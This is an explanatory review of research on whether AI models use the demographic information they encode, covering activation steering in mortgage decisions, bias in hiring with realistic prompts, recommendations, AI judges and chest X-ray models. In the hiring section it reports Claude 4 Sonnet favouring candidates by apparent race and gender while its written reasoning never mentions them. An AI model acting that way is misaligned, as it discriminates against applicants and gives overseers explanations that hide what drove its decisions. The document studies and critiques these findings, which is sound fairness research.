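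Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers, approved 409 of 1,500 applications with White-associated names (27.27%) and 407 of 1,500 with Black-associated names (27.13%). It made different decisions for the two members of a pair only 22 times, favouring the White-associated name 12 times and the Black-associated name 10 times. The paper's p-value of 0.83 means that a fair coin tossed 22 times would give a split at least this uneven 83% of the time. If the pairs are independent, a true gap of more than about one percentage point is unlikely. The score for "approve" minus the score for "deny" didn't differ noticeably between the groups either. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the model wasn't answering at random.

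The researchers then compared the activations at the last position of the prompt:

μ at layer l = average over pairs of (h with the Black-associated name − h with the White-associated name).

The length of this mean difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann think the model amplifies information about race from layer to layer but has learned not to act on it, and that it suppresses this information in the last layer as a second safeguard.

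The raw length exaggerates the growth, because activations also tend to get longer as layers add to the residual stream. According to the paper, the mean difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. A difference of 1,200 therefore means the activations were about 120,000 long.

The drop at the end may also come from the model rescaling its activation just before the output head. If the researchers saved the last activation after that step, the difference would have shrunk along with everything else. The cosine similarity of paired activations, which doesn't depend on their length, fell slightly in the last layer, whereas it should have risen if a safeguard had removed the difference.

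Sparse autoencoders did not show what the difference consists of. At four layers, the researchers ranked features by how strongly they varied with the race associated with the name, after accounting for credit score and the other details. The top features had no evident connection with race. The information may be spread across many features, or a dictionary of about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. The two lists of names may also differ in something besides race, such as how common the names are or how many tokens they contain.

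### Steering the decisions

To test whether the model could use the difference, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with it. Adding α times μ moves the activation towards the average for Black-associated names, and subtracting it moves the activation towards the average for White-associated names. They tested strengths α from 5 to 40 on 100 random pairs. In these pairs, Gemma had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names.

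| Original decision and name | Push towards | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, White-associated | Black average | At layers 18 to 24, almost all 32 became denials when α was 40 |
| Approved, Black-associated | White average | Much less effective |
| Denied, White-associated | Black average | No significant number of approvals |
| Denied, Black-associated | White average | No significant number of approvals |

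The paper calls this asymmetry a latent directional bias that no comparison of outputs could reveal. The last two rows are weak evidence of such a bias, because about 70% of the applications started as denials, and many of these presumably had poor credit scores and were far from approval whatever the name. The first two rows make a fairer comparison, since both start from approvals and differ in the direction of the push. However, the draft's account of the results, apparently by mistake, mentions denied applications with Black-associated names twice and approved ones not at all, which leaves the most useful comparison unclear.

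Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also approved both groups at similar rates while the mean difference grew across their layers. In Qwen, steering worked best in later layers and changed decisions most effectively for applicants with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama, steering produced no reliable results. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 50%, so the model was more likely to output something other than either answer. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Llama may be too small for the test and don't count the failure as evidence that the model is robust.

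The reversal in Qwen casts some doubt on the claim that steering uncovers a bias learned from society, because models trained on similar texts might be expected to pick up similar prejudices. The researchers conclude that each model suppresses the information in its own way, but the direction of the asymmetry could also depend on accidental features of each network.

### Forty times the average difference

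Encoding what a name suggests does not by itself make a model biased. A model needs such associations to discuss where a name is common or to write a believable character, and they may have no effect on a mortgage decision. Tripathy and Buckmann's argument therefore depends on their steering experiments, and it matters how strongly they steered the model.

The mean difference is about 1% of the size of an activation. With α at 40, the push is

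40 × 1% = 40% of the activation's size,

or 40 times the average difference between the two groups. Single pairs may differ by more than the average, since individual variation partly cancels out, so the ratio to a typical pair could be lower. Even so, the weakest push in the study was five times the average difference. Replacing one name with another is roughly the test at α = 1, and the researchers had already run it on 1,500 pairs. It changed 22 decisions, almost equally in both directions.

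A further experiment appeared to work at lower strengths. The researchers took the mean differences from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, an α of 10 was enough to turn all 32 approvals into denials. They infer that the late difference is an amplified signal and not accumulated noise. But they compared vectors at equal values of α, and the one from layer 46 is much longer. If the layer 24 vector had a length of 300, adding it at an α of 40 would change the activations by the same amount as adding the layer 46 vector, with its length of 1,200, at an α of 10. Scaling the vectors to equal length before comparing them would show whether the late one is still more effective.

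The same problem affects the placebo test, in which the researchers formed new pairs from names associated with the same race. The mean differences for these pairs were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals, but a weaker effect would be expected if the placebo pushes were shorter. The average is also bound to be small when both names come from one list, because the differences between them mostly cancel. When the names come from two lists, any property that separates the lists would survive averaging, whether it was race, social class or the rarity of the names.

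Tripathy and Buckmann reply to such doubts that their vectors changed decisions systematically, which meaningless noise should not do, and that pairs of same-race names did not have the same effect. They also report that certain prompts and very light fine-tuning could make Gemma treat the two groups unequally. These results are good evidence that equal approvals under one prompt don't guarantee equal approvals under another. They don't show that the original model had a suppressed bias, since any model that can distinguish the names could be trained to treat them unequally.

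They accept that representing demographic information may have legitimate uses, and leave open whether developers should remove it. They propose that regulators require vendors to show that adding demographic difference vectors at sensitive layers does not systematically change decisions. Such a test would need a limit on α and a comparison with random vectors of the same length. Otherwise a model could fail only because the added vector was large enough to disrupt it.

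### Hiring with realistic details

Ordinary changes to the task can expose a bias without steering. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs for information technology jobs and asked whether the company should interview the candidate. The names and pronouns suggested a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, which kept the gap between groups near zero in simple prompts.

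The researchers then added realistic details about the employer, such as the company's name, its locations and text about its culture from its careers page. In some prompts they also asked the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points. With a description of Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

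Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering eliminated the racial gap with the Meta description, but the gap returned when the models were also told to be highly selective. Models could also infer race from a university. The researchers removed identifying details from the CVs and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution, such as Howard, or a mainly White one, such as Georgetown. Open models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, which might partly reflect the models' associations with the universities themselves.

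Someone relying on the models' written reasoning would have missed the problem. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity, but it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams because her technical and leadership skills would transfer from government work. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Each explanation is plausible on its own, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for its addition, and the omission is visible only when the two are compared.

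### Removing the difference

Karvonen and Marks next edited the activations of four open models. For race and for gender, they found the direction u, of length 1, that separated the average activations of two groups, after adjusting for how much each number in the activation normally varies. They then changed every activation to

edited h = h − (h·u − b) · u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' average values of h·u. If those averages were 5 and 3, b would be 4, and every application would have the value 4 along this direction. Ordinary erasure sets the value to 0, which might be far from anything the model normally computes. In early trials, setting it to 0 left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

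They applied the edit at every layer and position, which usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios that signalled race and gender mostly through names and pronouns, but the edit also worked when the only clue was a university.

This is stronger evidence than the mortgage experiment that models use the group information they encode. The unedited models already treated the groups differently, and the edit removed that difference by moving activations to a point between the two groups. It didn't need a push of 40 times the natural difference, as that experiment did. The edit also had side effects. The table gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and the share of candidates accepted with realistic prompts.

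| Model | Change in MMLU accuracy, percentage points | Accepted before the edit | Accepted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The researchers attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting the bias. But moving two groups to the midpoint between them should leave the overall rate roughly unchanged. The 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B suggests that the edit also changed how the model judged candidates in general. Karvonen and Marks suspect that the Gemma-3 models are sensitive to such edits because their activations are exceptionally large. The size of the activations also helps to explain why a difference of 1,200 was only 1% of an activation in the mortgage study.

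Tripathy and Buckmann also tested Gemma-3 12B. When the model judged mortgage applications, steering it strongly towards the average for Black applicants led to denials. When it judged job candidates in realistic conditions, it favoured Black candidates. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but they show that the direction of a steering effect on one task doesn't reliably predict the direction of bias on another.

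Activations might still help predict which models will become biased. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found that when more race- and gender-related features influenced a model's decisions on simple prompts, the model tended to develop larger gaps on realistic ones. They drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and could have done the analysis in many ways.

### Recommendations that change with the user

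A mortgage decision has only two outcomes, so a small internal difference may leave it unchanged. A list of recommendations can vary much more. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface*, gave six families of open models the histories of people who had rated films, books or games, and asked for ten more titles. The prompts in a pair differed only in a statement about the user's gender, age or race, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". For each pair, the researchers calculated

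output shift = 1 − overlap of the two ranked lists,
internal shift = 1 − cosine similarity of the two activations.

The overlap gives more weight to titles near the top. The internal shift is an average across four depths in the model, with more weight on depths where a probe could better distinguish the groups.

The internal shift and the shift in the lists were only weakly related. Their rank correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.38 across models, subjects and attributes, and averages over the models never exceeded 0.224. Some users had a relatively large internal shift but similar lists, which an audit of outputs would miss.

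In most conditions, however, the output shift was already between 0.40 and 0.98, so these models' outputs mostly weren't equal. Some of the change may have had nothing to do with identity. If adding "The user owns a bicycle" altered a list just as much, an output shift of 0.5 would be weak evidence that gender affected the output. Random variation in the lists would also weaken their correlation with the activations.

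Lu and colleagues then removed a gender direction from the five most gender-sensitive layers of two Qwen models. In Qwen3-32B's film recommendations, the internal shift fell to about an eighth of its original value, but the output shift rose from 0.359 to 0.764. The output shift also rose in both Qwen2.5-7B conditions they measured. They call this a tension between internal and output fairness. Three other rows in their comparison are estimates.

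It may instead be a side effect of the edit. If removing the direction made the models less stable in general, lists would differ more between any two prompts, including two with the same meaning but different wording. Removing a random direction of the same size would help test this. The explanation also fits Karvonen and Marks's experience that setting a direction to zero could damage a model, while moving it to a midpoint worked.

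### Biased scores from AI judges

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other models. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven such judges with a design much like a matched-pair audit. They altered answers to 4,500 questions in ways that should not affect their quality. For example, they added that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, or that it came from an older model or an extremist. In a few versions, a language model reworded the answer or inserted citations while preserving its content.

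Unfavourable cues lowered the scores that all seven judges gave, by an average of 0.85 points out of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. Favourable cues had much smaller effects. Reports of dissatisfied reviewers caused the largest drop in Llama's scores, 1.56 points. Attributing an answer to a disfavoured social group lowered the score by 0.94 points on average, and by about 2 points on BBQ, the benchmark that tests for social bias.

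The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separated affected answers from ordinary ones. Adding it to the activation for an ordinary answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activation for an affected answer nearly restored the original score. A random vector of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. The right direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of the direction for a different type of bias, which suggests that the directions don't just raise or lower scores in general.

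The mortgage study lacks these controls. Xu and colleagues also draw a narrower conclusion. They claim that the direction is sufficient to change scores, but not that the judge normally uses it to produce its biased scores.

The directions could also help predict unfair scores. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find them, a simple linear classifier predicted whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point with a ROC-AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. In this case, the bias appears in both the judge's scores and its activations, which help predict when a score will be biased.

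### Race in chest X-rays

Researchers in medical imaging have debated for longer whether networks use the information they encode. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can't do. Race could also be recovered from networks trained only to detect disease. This raised the concern that such networks use race as a shortcut, a cue that helps with the training data but has no clinical basis.

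Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why this doesn't follow. Gichoya and colleagues had kept the disease network fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race, which amounts to a probe. Using colour and shape as their example, Glocker and colleagues describe three ways two tasks may be related. The tasks may depend on separate features, they may combine the same features differently, or their answers may be so closely related that solving one task largely solves the other.

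The second case is the important one. Suppose a network summarises each X-ray with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that

disease score = x₁ + x₂,
race score = x₁ − x₂.

Two patients with the values (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a disease score of 4, but their race scores are 2 and −2. A new final layer could separate them perfectly by race, but race has no effect on whether the network detects disease. Glocker and colleagues consider such a model potentially safe. In the third case, the disease score itself would carry information about race, and they advise against using the model.

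They also show that unequal error rates can come partly from the test data. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, 27% of White patients' scans but 16% of Black patients' scans showed pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Black patients were also younger on average. When the researchers resampled the test set to balance such differences, some but not all of the disparities in error rates disappeared.

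### Stronger encoding and larger error gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to look for a link between encoding and errors. The models differed in diagnosis, training method and settings. For each one, they measured how well a new final layer could predict a demographic attribute. They also measured the gap between groups in the more dangerous error: missing a disease or declaring an ill patient healthy.

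Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to identify healthy patients, 0.71 for race when it was to detect effusion, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect a collapsed lung. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* had earlier proposed using such correlations to test for shortcuts.

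Yang and colleagues acknowledge that encoding an attribute doesn't necessarily make a model unfair. A correlation across models doesn't show that the encoding causes the fairness gap, because a training setting might strengthen the encoding and widen the gap independently. Their interventions during training are better evidence. Some methods that correct for demographic shortcuts, including one that trains the network to remove group information from its features, largely closed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that the original models were using the information, at least on data from the same hospital.

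The improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest in new settings. This result is compatible with Glocker and colleagues' argument that a model may ignore what it encodes, because a cue that makes no difference at one hospital could still become harmful at another where it is related to disease differently.

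### Later evidence from X-ray models

Since then, many developers have adopted foundation models, large encoders adaptable to several diagnoses. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found that the features of one such encoder differed more between racial groups, and between men and women, than those of a model trained directly for diagnosis. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear classifier on another foundation model's features identified patients' demographic attributes from 480 X-rays better than three experienced radiologists did.

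Some of this encoding does not come from learning to diagnose. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews evidence that race is about as easy to detect in single-disease models as in a model trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that the diagnostic models learned little or no racial shortcut. The patient's position during the scan and the overall distribution of grey tones can help reveal race, so a network might encode race just by preserving general properties of the image.

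In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) contrast what a foundation model encodes with what its final linear step uses. If removing race from the features hardly changed diagnostic accuracy, that would suggest that the final step relied little on race. A small average change could still hide larger changes for one group, so researchers would also need to measure the gaps between groups before and after removing it.

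*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces unequal errors to the cut-off that turns a model's score into a diagnosis. Across 299 chest X-ray models, ROC-AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups for any model at either of two hospitals. But with one cut-off for everyone, false-positive rates differed significantly in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other.

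A small example shows how both can be true:

| | Scores of healthy patients | Scores of ill patients | False positives with a cut-off of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0 of 3 |
| Second group | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1 of 3 |

The model ranks patients perfectly within each group, so both groups have a ROC-AUC of 1. But scores in the second group are 0.2 higher, so one healthy patient scores above the cut-off. As with the logic questions that a probe answered better than the model, the ranking is sound but the cut-off is wrong for some cases.

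The gap barely depended on the encoder's training. Its median size was 0.089 for encoders trained on the natural mix of patients and 0.096 for those trained on racially balanced data. An encoder with random weights, which had learned nothing about X-rays, had a gap of 0.093. The encoder's training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The model might still use race, because even a random network passes on much of the image, and the final layer could have learned to use race-related information from it.

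*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites evidence that models can behave unfairly even after developers have removed demographic information from their representations. In the example above, comparing false-positive rates between the groups would reveal the problem without any need to examine the model's internals.
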